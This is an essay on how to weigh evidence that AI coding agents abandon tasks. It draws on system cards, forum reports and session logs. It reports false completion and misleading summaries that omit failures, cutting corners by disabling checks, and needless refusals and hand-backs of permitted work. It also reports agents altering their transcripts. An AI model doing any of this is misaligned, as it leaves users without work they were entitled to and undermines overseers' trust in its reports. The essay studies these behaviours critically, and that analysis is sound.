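# Standards of evidence for reports that language models abandon assigned tasks

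## What it means for a model to abandon a task

A language model is a program that generates text. People increasingly use language models as agents that carry out assigned tasks, such as repairing software, over many steps with tools that read files, run commands or search the web. A model abandons a task when the model itself ends the work with part of it undone, although it could have continued and had no good reason to stop.

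Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's pre-release tests, lists "excessive hesitation and early stopping" among the themes in feedback from pilot users. It also cautions that some of the feedback does not match the trends the company found when it measured related behaviour more precisely. Such complaints are hard to interpret partly because "it stopped early" can describe several different events, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an agent runs.

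### How a run works and what ends it

A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from the first instruction to the last action. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model requests, and decides when the run continues or ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and the model generates a reply. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command", the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user and the run ends.

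A developer might ask an agent to fix 50 errors reported by a type checker, a program that finds certain mistakes in code without running it. The model requests a run of the checker, and the harness returns the 50 errors. The model reads the affected files, edits one, and requests another run, which returns 46 errors. After dozens more steps, the checker reports no errors. The model then describes its changes in two sentences, without a tool call, and the loop ends. Anthropic's guide to the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, gives a smaller example with three failing tests, in which the model calls tools in each of three turns and writes only text in the fourth.

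The loop ends when the model sends a reply with no tool call, even if work remains. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes the end-of-loop signal as mechanical and not semantic, because it means only that the loop has ended, whether or not the model has finished. For example, if the model makes 20 fixes and then writes that it will now turn to the other 30, but includes no tool call in that reply, the loop ends. Copilot also has a separate signal with which the model can declare the task complete. In autonomous mode, if the model stops without sending that signal, the harness automatically sends a message telling it to keep working. In ordinary chat, the harness sends no such message. The same reply can therefore end a run in one mode and barely interrupt it in the other, so whether a model appears to have given up always depends partly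 on the harness.

The context window can also affect where a run stops. It is the maximum number of tokens that a model can use in one call, input and output together. Because the history grows with every step, a long run can fill the window, and many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary. The Agent SDK guide warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. So a model that stops after 20 fixes may no longer have the words "all 50" in its prompt.

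The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and users rarely see it. Codex adds a similar message, which Bolin notes includes instructions on when to ask the user's permission before running a command. A model that seems timid because it asks a question may therefore be following instructions.

In sampling, software picks each next token at random, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns. Two runs of the same task under the same settings can therefore differ, and one may finish the list while the other stops at item 20. This is why test designers repeat trials. In the benchmark behind *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025), each model attempted each scenario about 240 times with varied details, even though the temperature, which controls how much the draws vary, was fairly low, at 0.4.

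Many models also write reasoning text before they reply. The transcript, the stored record of a run, may include this text, and anyone who wants to know why a model stopped will look there first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the text's accuracy as uncertain. It adds that when the reasoning is very long, a second copy of the model occasionally summarizes the rest. In Codex, the harness receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block.

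### Six endings that leave work undone

Now suppose the developer comes back and finds 30 of the 50 errors still there. At least six different things could have happened. The messages below are invented but ordinary.

| Ending | What happened after the twentieth fix | Last thing the user sees | Task abandonment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declined to edit the other files, although the request was harmless | "I can't change the remaining files." | Yes |
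| False completion | The model stopped and presented the job as finished | "I've fixed the type errors." | Yes, if it could have gone on |
| Hand-back | The model asked for permission that the request had already given | "I've fixed 20 so far. Shall I continue?" | Yes |
| Capability failure | The model tried the other 30 and its edits did not work | "I've fixed the errors I could." | No |
| External stop | The harness reached its limit on turns | A notice about a limit, or nothing | No |
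| Justified stop | The other files were read-only, and the model had checked | "I can't change the remaining files." | No |

A refusal is a reply in which the model writes that it will not do all or part of the task. In software logs, the word has a narrower meaning. Each reply from Anthropic's models carries a code for why it ended, and according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the code "refusal" comes from safety classifiers, which screen for prohibited content. Such a stop is close to an external stop, since a filter ended the reply and not the model's own wording. A model that declines in ordinary prose would normally return "end_turn", the code for a reply that reached its natural end. A false completion, a hand-back and an honest report that the files are read-only would normally return the same code. The code therefore helps to identify external stops but does little to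 distinguish the other cases from one another.

False completion is the ending users are most likely to miss, because the message matches what a successful run would produce. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, a practitioner's account by Fu, describes agents that write a couple of easy tests, pass them and declare the task done without meeting the real requirement. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic tested only the reporting half of this behaviour. It gave models transcripts of coding work that had gone partly wrong, with failing tests or missing features, and asked them to summarise the work as if it were their own. Opus 4.8 left out the important problems in 3.7% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, in 27.6%. Because the transcripts were ready-made, these figures don't measure how often the models leave work unfinished.

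In a hand-back, the model returns the work to the user. Pilot users of Opus 4.8 complained of unnecessary follow-up questions and of being told to go to bed, which the card treats as a strange recurring issue. Under the ending rule, a question without a tool call stops the loop just as a final answer does, so a developer who has left for lunch comes back to a question and 30 unfixed errors.

Capability failure means that the model kept trying and could not do the work. Roig read 900 transcripts from three models by hand and found malformed tool calls, replies stuck in repetition and poor recovery from errors. A malformed call can be mistaken for a decision to stop, because a harness that cannot parse it may register no call at all. Capability failure can also be hard to distinguish from false completion. A model that reports success after overlooking 30 errors has failed at checking, but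 that explanation does not fit a model that had the 30 errors listed in its prompt. Anthropic argues in the Opus 4.8 card that knowing omission becomes a more likely explanation as models improve, because recent models more often notice the relevant fact and still leave it out.

External stops come from a limit, an error or a setting that the model doesn't control. In the Agent SDK's example of the three failing tests, a limit of two turns would have ended the run before the first edit. Cost caps, crashes and full context windows can also end a run early. Some external causes are harder to identify. According to Anthropic's documentation, a model may return an empty reply with the code "end_turn" when a harness inserts extra text after each tool result. The model then appears in the log to have simply quit, although the formatting caused the stop.

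Stopping is justified when a task is impossible, harmful or too unclear to continue. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, offer a usable test for impossible tasks. They added obstacles to solvable repair tasks and specified, for each obstacle, what an agent must observe before stopping is reasonable. For a write-protected folder, the agent must have an edit denied and must also either inspect who owns the files or try and fail to change the permissions. They call stopping before that point premature handoff. In the 50-error case, then, "I can't change the remaining files" may be a justified stop or an abandonment, depending on whether the model ran a single earlier command that the user never saw. Chen and colleagues also include tasks in which the reported bug is already gone, so a model that stops has no work left to do.

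Researchers sometimes group together endings that a user would want to distinguish. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents can build whole software projects from a description, has a "non-finish" category that includes both agents that stopped to wait for the user and agents that ran out of time. Chen and colleagues count three consecutive replies without a tool call as hitting a limit of the framework, though in Codex the model would end its own turn with the first such reply.

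To count as abandoning a task, a model must have been able to continue and have had no good reason to stop. Its final message cannot establish either condition. Forcing the model to keep going gives some evidence about whether it could have continued. Fu reports that a crude loop that does this improves results a lot, which suggests that many of those agents could still have done useful work. This doesn't show whether they had a good reason to stop.

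### What "agentic laziness" covers

The closest thing to an official name for this behaviour is agentic "laziness". Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 system card defines it as the phenomenon in which models "stop working on a problem prematurely, give incomplete answers, or cut corners on tasks". This definition covers false completion, hand-back and refusal partway through without distinguishing them. "Incomplete answers" also includes capability failures, since a model may leave an answer incomplete because it did not know how to finish it. "Cut corners" also covers runs in which the model did every part of the job badly. For example, a model cuts corners if it clears all 50 errors from the checker's list by switching the checker off.

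The definition appears in a passage on context windows. Anthropic writes that it trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of its window it had used, so that the model would learn to wrap up near the limit and to persist when the limit was far off. The company found this, along with other measures, effective at limiting laziness, but the passage gives no rate and does not separate the contribution of each measure. Some early endings are therefore trained behaviour. A model that wraps up at 20 errors because its window is nearly full is doing what its developer intended. Whether that counts as abandonment depends on whether the harness would have let it continue after compaction.

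### Four claims that a report can make

A report of abandonment may claim that a model abandoned a task, that this happens at some rate, that a particular factor causes it, or that it shows something about the model's motives. People move from one claim to the next within a paragraph, even though each needs evidence that the previous one did not.

One transcript can establish that a model abandoned a task if it shows 30 fixable errors, no limit reached and a final reply from the model. Because the model's outputs are sampled, the transcript is weak evidence about what the model will do in the next run.

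A rate needs a denominator, the number of runs in which the behaviour could have occurred, including the uneventful ones. It also needs a coding rule, which sets out how to label each run as abandoned or not. *NL2Repo-Bench* has both. One model, Qwen3-Thinking, terminated early in 51 of the benchmark's 104 tasks (49.0%). The rule counts any run in which the agent declared itself finished within 100 rounds, so the rate depends heavily on that cut-off and would include quick successes.

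Without a denominator it is easy to get even the direction of the problem wrong. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when coding agents first reach a correct fix and how long they go on afterwards, across three benchmarks and five models. In the runs that solved the task, a median of 35–60% of the steps came after the first correct fix, depending on the setting. Someone who watched only those runs would complain that agents do not know when to quit. (The figure covers solved runs, so it cannot show how often the unsolved ones ended too soon.)

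Showing that a factor causes the behaviour requires comparing rates from at least two sets of runs that differ in that factor and as little else as possible. If a model abandons the 50-error task more often in March than in February, the model may have changed, but so may the harness, the system prompt or the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Chen and colleagues instead made a change themselves, giving agents a tool for escalating to a human and instructions for its use. The share of runs that used up their whole budget on an obstacle fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, which is good evidence that the tool and its instructions together reduced pointless persistence on these tasks. The change also produced a few premature handoffs. Its effect was large for some models and close to zero for one that rarely called the tool, so a cause found in one model may not carry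 over to another.

Claims about motive attribute the stop to the model's aims or beliefs, such as a disposition to save effort. Fu proposes that agents guess at a grader and do just enough to satisfy it, but concedes that the reason for the behaviour remains unclear. The Opus 4.8 card contains a similar claim. Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The resulting review mentions a pattern in which the model stops early and presents this as a principled limitation, and it refers to evidence from the model's internal activity that suggests "awareness of the shortcut". Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable, but the review gives no figures or experimental details for the pattern, so readers cannot assess the evidence.

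Researchers can establish what causes a model to stop without knowing its motive. Suppose an experiment shows that the model leaves more of the 50 errors unfixed when its context window is nearly full. A disposition to save effort would have this effect, but so would a trained habit of wrapping up near the limit or a mistaken estimate of the room left. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs situations in which they would lead the model to stop at different points, such as when the window is nearly full but the model has been explicitly told that compaction will follow.

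## Judging a single report

Most claims of abandonment begin as a screenshot, a forum post or one saved transcript. To judge such an item, a reader needs to know who posted it, what it leaves out, whether anyone can authenticate it, and which of the four claims it could support.

### Tracing the report and finding what is missing

The first step is to find the person who watched the run, because they can answer questions about it. Second-hand accounts can make this impossible. *Claude Keeps Cutting Off Conversations Mid-Task, Users Report*, an article on a site about AI tools, describes a pattern among users but links to no posts, names no users and gives no count. The article is worth following up, but it is not yet evidence that a model abandoned a particular task.

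A screenshot often leaves out context that the original poster has. In August 2026 the AI commentator Wes Roth posted screenshots of coding agents that kept opening YouTube, and joked that he was yelling at them to get back to work. He later explained, according to NDTV (2026), that he had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, access to his computer to build a wiki and a voice assistant for a video game. The agents appeared to be watching footage of the game to gather information for that work.

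A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini sometimes breaks down, writes spam text* has a reasonable list of details to request from a poster: the software version, the operating system, the model selected, whether it was running as an agent or in ordinary chat, and the prompt just before the failure. The earlier turns, any standing instructions, the effort setting and the date belong on the list too.

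Two reports from the forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, show how much these details matter. The user who posted *Funny Derailing of Gemini Pro for Lint Errors* gave the dated version of Gemini, the version of Cursor and the exact prompt ("fix my lint errors please"), and wrote that the model had derailed three times from a clean chat, and only on this request. Anyone with the same software could try to reproduce this. The post *Cursor gemini model doesnt do the fix on the first try* contains only the last line or so of output, in which the model announces an edit, and a remark that the agent then fails and returns early. Readers can't tell from this whether the model left out the tool call or Cursor failed to read it.

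A report may even name the wrong model. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code (2026) describe a setting that lists up to three fallback models, which the program tries in order when the main one is overloaded or unavailable. The date of a run also matters, because companies keep changing the software around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a month of complaints to three product changes, none of which affected the API, through which developers call the model directly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, one of these changes lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. Two people who left the setting at its default could therefore have run the same model at different effort levels a week apart.

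Authentication is harder, because anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking a screenshot, or crop out the instruction that told the model to stop. A transcript holds more than a screenshot, but it is an ordinary file that can also be edited. Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* (2026) reports that, before an update in July 2026, long-running agents could silently alter the stored transcripts. It is better to have a record that the poster does not control, such as a conversation link that the developer hosts or a request number that the developer can look up. Without such a record, the poster's honesty matters much less if a stranger reruns the prompt and gets the same behaviour.

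Posters tend to make several claims at once, and their evidence may support only some of them. A typical complaint, invented here, is "Claude quit on me again, it's got so lazy since the update." "Quit on me" describes an event, "again" suggests a rate, "since the update" names a cause, and "lazy" attributes a motive. A screenshot could support the first claim, but the other three would need more evidence.

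### Why striking screenshots are always available

Suppose one run in 100,000 ends strangely and users start a million runs a day. About ten runs a day will then end strangely, even if the model hasn't changed. Readers may see screenshots of all ten but none of the other 999,990, because users don't post ordinary runs.

The number of posts per day is roughly N × p × s, where N is the number of runs per day, p is the share of runs that end strangely, and s is the share of strange endings that somebody posts. If users post one strange ending in a hundred, a new screenshot appears about every ten days. If one of these spreads widely and people start looking for more, they may post one in ten, and a screenshot then appears every day even though p has not changed.

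A likelihood ratio shows how little the next screenshot should change anyone's mind about p. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying a reader's prior odds on the first hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose the first hypothesis is that strange endings have become ten times as common, at one run in 10,000, and the second is that they still occur in one run in 100,000. With a million runs a day and one strange ending in ten posted, there would be about 70 posts a week under the first hypothesis and about seven under the second. If the posts are independent, the probability of at least one in a week is practically 100% under the first and 99.9% under the second, so the ratio is about 1.001. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the rate had risen should still put the chance at about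 20% after seeing a screenshot that week.

Suppose that someone draws a single run at random from the developer's logs and it is one of the strange ones. That outcome is ten times as probable under the first hypothesis, so odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, and the reader's probability for that hypothesis rises from 20% to 71%. The transcript could match the one on social media word for word and differ only in how it reached the reader.

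A count of posts is more informative than a single post, but it gives only the product of N, p and s, and outsiders rarely know N or s. The kind of ending also affects s, because a refusal with a funny line in it makes a better post than an agent that quietly stops after 20 of 50 fixes. Famous cases therefore probably over-represent odd refusals and under-represent false completions, which the user may not notice.

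The same arithmetic gives much stronger support to the claim that a behaviour can happen at all. If the behaviour were impossible, no genuine transcript of it could exist, so the main doubts are whether the transcript is forged, cropped or misread. One well-authenticated transcript can establish that the behaviour is possible, however many other runs pass without it. A good report also suggests a test, as the lint-error post does by giving a prompt that anyone can send again.

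### Cursor's assistant and the racing game

In March 2025 a user named janswist reported on Cursor's forum that Cursor could not get past 750–800 lines of code. The user had installed it the day before, on a trial, and was making a racing game. janswist asked why it had stopped and posted an image of the model's reply. Gülen (2025), in *Cursor AI just told a dev to "Learn to code"*, quotes it: "I cannot generate code for you, as that would be completing your work." By 13 March the thread, *Cursor told me I should learn coding* (2025), was the top story on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links.

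At that point the report was decent evidence of a refusal. It gave the operating system but not the model, the mode or the preceding prompts. Some of the missing details emerged when other users replied in *Cursor told me I should learn coding*. One user had three files of more than 1,500 lines each and had never seen such a refusal, which is evidence against a fixed limit on length. janswist then found a similar reply in the program's history and admitted to "basically nagging it to continue".

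The most useful reply in *Cursor told me I should learn coding* came from someone writing on Cursor's behalf, with a screenshot dated 17 March, four days after the story had reached the top of Hacker News. It said that janswist seemed to have pressed the Quick Question button. In that mode, Cursor tells the model, here Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that it cannot write code and may only answer in text. If that is right, the model was following an instruction that the user had not seen, rather than abandoning the task. The reason it gave did not mention that instruction, which is one example of why a model's account of its own conduct needs separate testing.

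The explanation is plausible, but Cursor's representative inferred from the screenshot which button janswist had used, and wrote only that the ordinary submit button would "likely" have produced the code. The explanation also doesn't account for the 800-line barrier, which janswist had run into before asking about it. Someone could test the explanation for the refusal by sending the same request several times through each button. janswist suggested testing for the barrier by asking for a game through Cursor's inline editing command and watching what happens at around 800 lines.

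### Gemini's announcements that it was giving up

In the summer of 2025, users posted screenshots in which Google's Gemini appeared to quit in despair. *Google Gemini struggles to write code* describes one that Duncan Haldane, chief executive of JITX, posted in June. Gemini called itself a fool and the code "cursed", and wrote that it could no longer be trusted and was deleting the project. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a redditor it's cautiously optimistic* covers a Reddit post in which Gemini, running in Cursor, repeatedly failed to fix a bug and then called itself a disgrace.

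Haldane posted under his own name, which helps establish where the report came from. But Gemini can announce a deletion without making the tool call needed to carry it out. A claim that Gemini "uninstalled itself" should be supported by the command, its result and the state of the computer afterwards. Without them, a screenshot shows only that Gemini can write such an announcement.

Capability failure is also a possible explanation in the Reddit case, because the despairing text came after repeated attempts to fix the bug. The model may have been unable to find a fix and produced dramatic text while trying. One Reddit commenter guessed that it had picked up the tone from programmers' miserable comments in its training data. That could plausibly explain the wording, but not why the fixes failed.

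Less dramatic reports about Gemini suggest that the harness may be at fault. A subscriber who posted *Issues with Gemini 2.5 Pro* on Cursor's forum wrote that Gemini sometimes stopped mid-process in Cursor, and that a stray formatting marker had appeared at the start of a reply. Neither problem occurred in Google's own apps. In *Agent mode stops on o3 and gemini-pro-2.5*, a user sent one prompt to Gemini and to OpenAI's o3 in Cursor, and agent mode failed with both. The output in the post ends with a promise to start on the tasks directory. When models from two companies fail in the same way in one program, the cause is more likely to be the program or the project's own rules than either model.

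Users can also be too quick to blame the software. *PSA*, a post on Google's developer forum, attributed an "Agent terminated" error to the code editor rather than the model and reported that version 1.22.2 had fixed it. Another user replied that the agent kept terminating. Perhaps two faults produced the same message, or perhaps the fix was incomplete. The original poster's recovery after an update is consistent with both explanations.

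### Claude Opus 4.8 and the ended conversations

*Claude Keeps Cutting Off Conversations Mid-Task, Users Report* describes complaints that Claude ends conversations in the middle of dull jobs, such as formatting a document, with remarks like "let's just leave it there for today, we've done enough". It also reports that this became noticeably worse with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.8*).

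The article describes Claude as using a real tool for ending conversations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the tool is meant as a last resort in persistently abusive chats, or for users who explicitly ask Claude to end the chat. Ending a formatting job would be well outside that purpose. If Claude did use the tool, the user should be unable to send further messages in that conversation. If a screenshot shows only the farewell and the user can still reply, Claude has handed the work back without using the tool. Even after a chat is ended, the user can easily rerun the task by editing and retrying an earlier message, which creates a new branch from the same history.

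"Worse with Opus 4.8" is a claim about rates, but the article gives no counts for either model. An earlier article on the same site, *Claude Opus Is Stopping Mid-Task and Asking If It Should Quit*, reported that Opus 4.7 stopped to ask "should we stop here?" or offered a menu with an option to pause. Handing a task back to the user this way differs from closing the conversation, but the earlier report weakens any suggestion that reluctance to carry on began with 4.8.

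Users disagree about how lazy Claude Opus 4.8 is. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a long collection of first-hand reactions, includes one user who finds the model "absurdly lazy on complex tasks" and another who finds it smarter but lazier than 4.7. The collection concludes that 4.8 is probably much less lazy than 4.7, and criticizes people who "draw global conclusions from local data". These users may all be describing their own work accurately, since their tasks and settings differed.

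The software version also matters. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.206* (2026), a third-party summary of the 9 July release, lists a new requirement that Claude give an explicit warning before ending a conversation for sustained abuse. The summary does not mention unfinished tasks, so it gives no reason to think the change was a response to these complaints. However, reports from June and August may concern models under different instructions.

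The article guesses that the cause is training against flattery that went too far, or training to wrap up long chats. Anthropic's own tests, as *Opus 4.8 Part 2* summarises them, are mixed. Opus 4.8 preferred easier tasks to harder ones, unlike earlier models, but it gave low priority to being able to end conversations. Neither result measures how often it stops work. The article alone doesn't establish that this happened even once. A single first-hand transcript that included the tool call would be stronger evidence than the whole article.

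### What medicine does with a single case

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient develops a rash after taking a drug. One common aid is the Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. It has ten questions, each worth a few points. Doctors add up the points and rate the drug as a definite cause (9 or more), probable (5 to 8), possible (1 to 4) or doubtful (0 or less). Two of the questions are whether the reaction eased when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether it came back when the patient took it again.

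Cursor's Quick Question mode can take the place of the drug. The table shows five of the ten questions applied to the refusal janswist reported. The other five, such as those about dose and blood levels, add no points here.

| Naranjo question | Points | Counterpart in the Cursor case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | Yes +2, no −1 | Did the refusal follow a press of Quick Question? | +2, if Cursor read the screenshot correctly |
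| Did it ease on withdrawal? | Yes +1 | Does the submit button produce code? | 0 without a test |
| Did it return on reintroduction? | Yes +2, no −1 | Does Quick Question bring the refusal back? | 0 without a test |
| Could something else have caused it? | Yes −1, no +2 | Could the long file or the nagging explain it? | 0, unclear |
| Is there objective evidence? | Yes +1 | Is there more than the user's word? | +1 for the screenshot |

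The total is 3, or "possible". Successful withdrawal and reintroduction would raise it to 6, or "probable", for a few minutes' work.

To test a suspected factor, the tester first reruns the prompt unchanged to see whether the behaviour recurs, then removes only that factor, and finally puts it back. Because an agent may have altered files, the tester has to restore the project to its original state before each run. One user in *Cursor told me I should learn coding* described part of such a test, reporting that Gemini refused to write code when asked in Turkish but started at once when given the same prompt in English. Going back to the Turkish prompt several times, each in a fresh chat, would complete the test.

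The comparison with medicine fails first because of chance. A rash usually persists while the patient takes the drug, so its disappearance after the drug is withdrawn is evidence that the drug caused it. A model, however, may stop early in one run and finish the next under the same conditions. If it stops early in 5% of runs, the next run will probably go well whatever the tester removes. Even if the suspected factor is the sole cause of early stopping, a good run after its removal is only about 1.05 times as likely as it would be if the factor had no effect. If the model stops early in 90% of runs, the same good run is 10 times as likely.

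A failed attempt to reproduce a behavior can also be due to chance. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's attempt to provoke the model into using Anthropic's new tool for ending conversations. The model kept chatting, but this was one attempt, based on one person's idea of provocation. Anthropic's advice on safe mode, which starts Claude Code with a clean configuration, is that if a problem disappears there, part of the user's configuration is the cause. This is sound for a fault that appears every time, but an intermittent fault may be absent from a single run by chance. Testing for it takes repeated runs in both modes, and the number needed depends on how often the fault occurs.

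The tester has one advantage over the doctor, because a new chat can start from exactly the same text as the old one, while a patient's body carries the effects of the first dose into the second. Memory features remove this advantage by bringing in material from earlier conversations. For one user in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the model habitually pushed back only in incognito mode, with memory off. A tester who opens a "clean" chat may therefore accidentally remove the relevant factor.

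A doctor treats the same patient throughout, but a company may update a hosted model or its harness between Monday's runs and Tuesday's, possibly without telling the tester. Alternating runs with and without the factor on the same day reduces that risk. Naranjo and colleagues set the scale's point values for drug reactions, and those values do not carry over to models, so the scale works better there as a checklist than as a score. Even in medicine, a "definite" rating applies to only one patient. To learn how common the rash is, doctors have to count everyone who took the drug, including those who had no rash.

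## Judging many complaints and users' own session logs

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a surge of complaints comes from more failures, more use or a greater readiness to post. OpenAI investigated a surge of complaints about Codex and published its findings in October 2025, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Code in April 2026. In the Claude Code case, a user had already analysed thousands of stored sessions and concluded, among other things, that Claude had begun to stop work early.

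### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Complaints about Codex grew around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), neither the Codex team's own use of the product nor its main usage figures showed an obvious problem. The team still had a group of engineers spend a full week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

The team first released a new version of the /feedback command, which users run to report a conversation from inside the program, so that engineers could trace the conversation to the machine that had served it. The team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. It also moved all OpenAI staff onto the setup that customers used and removed over 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off.

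The engineers found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline. They fitted statistical models to see which features of a request, such as the software version, the time of day or the hardware, predicted whether users kept using Codex. They also ran the same tests on each type of hardware. Both methods pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI withdrew. Another bug sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

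Compaction matters more for abandonment. Tibo reports that a growing share of sessions used compaction and that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. So results can get worse even if the model stays the same. If an agent finishes 90% of tasks without compaction and 75% with it, raising the share of tasks that need compaction from 10% to 40% lowers the overall completion rate from 88.5% to 84%.

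Some users noticed a real problem but misidentified its cause. They reported that tasks took much longer than expected, which sounds like slow servers, but when the team measured response times, they had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying commands with longer and longer time limits. Codex also had more users, who used it more often, so complaints could have risen even if the failure rate hadn't.

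The team missed at least one fault, which a developer outside the company reported two months later. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to environment variables, the settings a program passes to other programs it starts. Some of these tell a program where to find the libraries it needs. From version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025, Codex deleted them at startup. A numerical program that Codex ran could then fail to find its fast library and silently use a slow one. Fitch checked for the fault by printing the variable in an ordinary terminal and again from inside Codex, then comparing the results. In his test, a calculation that took 2.71 seconds with the bug took 0.239 seconds without it. He also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics processors, but gives no timings for them.

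In its January 2026 release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirmed the bug, described slowdowns of more than tenfold, and thanked Fitch for the investigation. In the notes to its fix, OpenAI added that it had introduced the deletion as a general security precaution, not because of a known threat. Neither document supports Fitch's suggestion that this was the cause the October team had been looking for. The bug arrived two weeks after the launch around which complaints had grown, and it affected only certain setups. It slowed work down but did not make the model abandon its task, although a slow command may hit a time limit and end a run.

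Still, the bug shows that tests can miss a real fault. OpenAI's October tests covered every version from 0.40 onwards, including versions from before and after the change, but did not expose the bug, presumably because the test tasks didn't depend on the deleted variables.

### Who wrote the Claude Code report

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that it drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days. By late April, Fortune (2026) had reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. The reactions show that many people sympathised with the complaint, but not how many of them had seen the same thing in their own runs.

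The press treated the analysis as Laurenzo's. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that a LinkedIn post tied the GitHub account to her and that Claude had generated the report. Another GitHub account has a copy of the report, which benvanik (2026) introduces in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* as produced by Claude "based on my extensive data". A closing note in Claude's name credits "Ben" with building the analysis software. A Hacker News user called noxa also claimed to be the author and linked to a page on the benvanik account.

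These accounts are consistent if Laurenzo filed the complaint, Ben Vanik supplied the logs and the software, and Claude wrote the text. In that case, Laurenzo and Vanik are not independent sources, and the 6,852 sessions come largely or entirely from one very heavy user. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes Laurenzo as writing that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but the report has no separate figures for them.

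Nobody seems to have checked the report's sums. It reports 173 hits for the stop script, a program that catches certain phrases when Claude tries to end its turn. The categories in the same table add up to 149, and the daily counts add up to 176 even though they cover only some of the projects. These errors are small, but they are a reason to recompute the important figures from the logs. *Claude Code EAP Report*, an analysis of 518 sessions by another user, shcv, handles this better. It uses a language model to classify tasks and draft prose, but ordinary code produces most of its numbers.

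### What the session logs can support

The logs run from 30 January to 1 April 2026 and contain 234,760 tool calls. benvanik divides them into a good period up to 12 February, a transition, and a degraded period from 8 March. Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited in the good period, 2.8 in the transition, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The user interrupted Claude 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the good period and 5.9 times in the degraded one.

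These are the report's best measurements, because the software logged reads, edits and interruptions throughout, and each figure has a denominator. They are decent evidence that Claude's way of working changed in these projects, but none of them measures abandonment. An agent can read very little and still finish the job, and an interruption means the user stopped the model.

The baseline is also unstable. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3, 5.2 and 2.8 in the next three. The good period's 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of its total, which implies only about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two periods. With so few edits, one or two unusual tasks in those first weeks could have changed the average a lot.

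The user's work changed as well. benvanik describes running one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Agents may read less when they are adding to code they have just written than when they are learning an old codebase. The model probably changed too, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and the logs begin in January. Without a comparison group, readers can't separate these causes from a change in the product.

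Such a group would not have been hard to create. Majromax, a commenter on Hacker News, asked whether anyone had sent the same prompts through both a Claude Code subscription and the API. If the subscription had got worse but the model had not, only the subscription runs should have produced worse results. The report contains no such test.

### The stop script and the zero before 8 March

The stop script produced the figure most relevant to abandonment. When Claude is about to end a turn, the script searches Claude's last message for nearly 50 phrases, such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point". If it finds one, it blocks the ending and sends Claude an instruction to continue, at most once per turn. benvanik reports 173 hits in the 17 days from 8 March and none before that.

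Many of the hits have little to do with stopping. The largest category, with 73 hits, is what the report calls ownership dodging, where Claude attributes a failure to something other than its own changes. Under the project's rules, no failure counted as pre-existing, so the script would also have caught a true statement that a test was already broken. Asking permission accounts for 40 hits, premature stopping for 18, and excuses about the length of the session for four. Those 62 are the most likely to be cases of abandonment, though the script did not check whether any work was left. The script stops at the first match and checks for ownership phrases first, so the other categories may be undercounted. In its closing note, Claude nevertheless described all 173 hits as times it had "tried to stop working".

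The zero is the bigger problem. It would be strong evidence if the script had been running since January, or if someone had later run it on the older logs. The report gives no installation date and doesn't mention a search of the older logs. It says the script was unnecessary in the good period and that each phrase was added after a specific incident. This suggests the script did not exist until the trouble began, in which case it could not have recorded any earlier hits.

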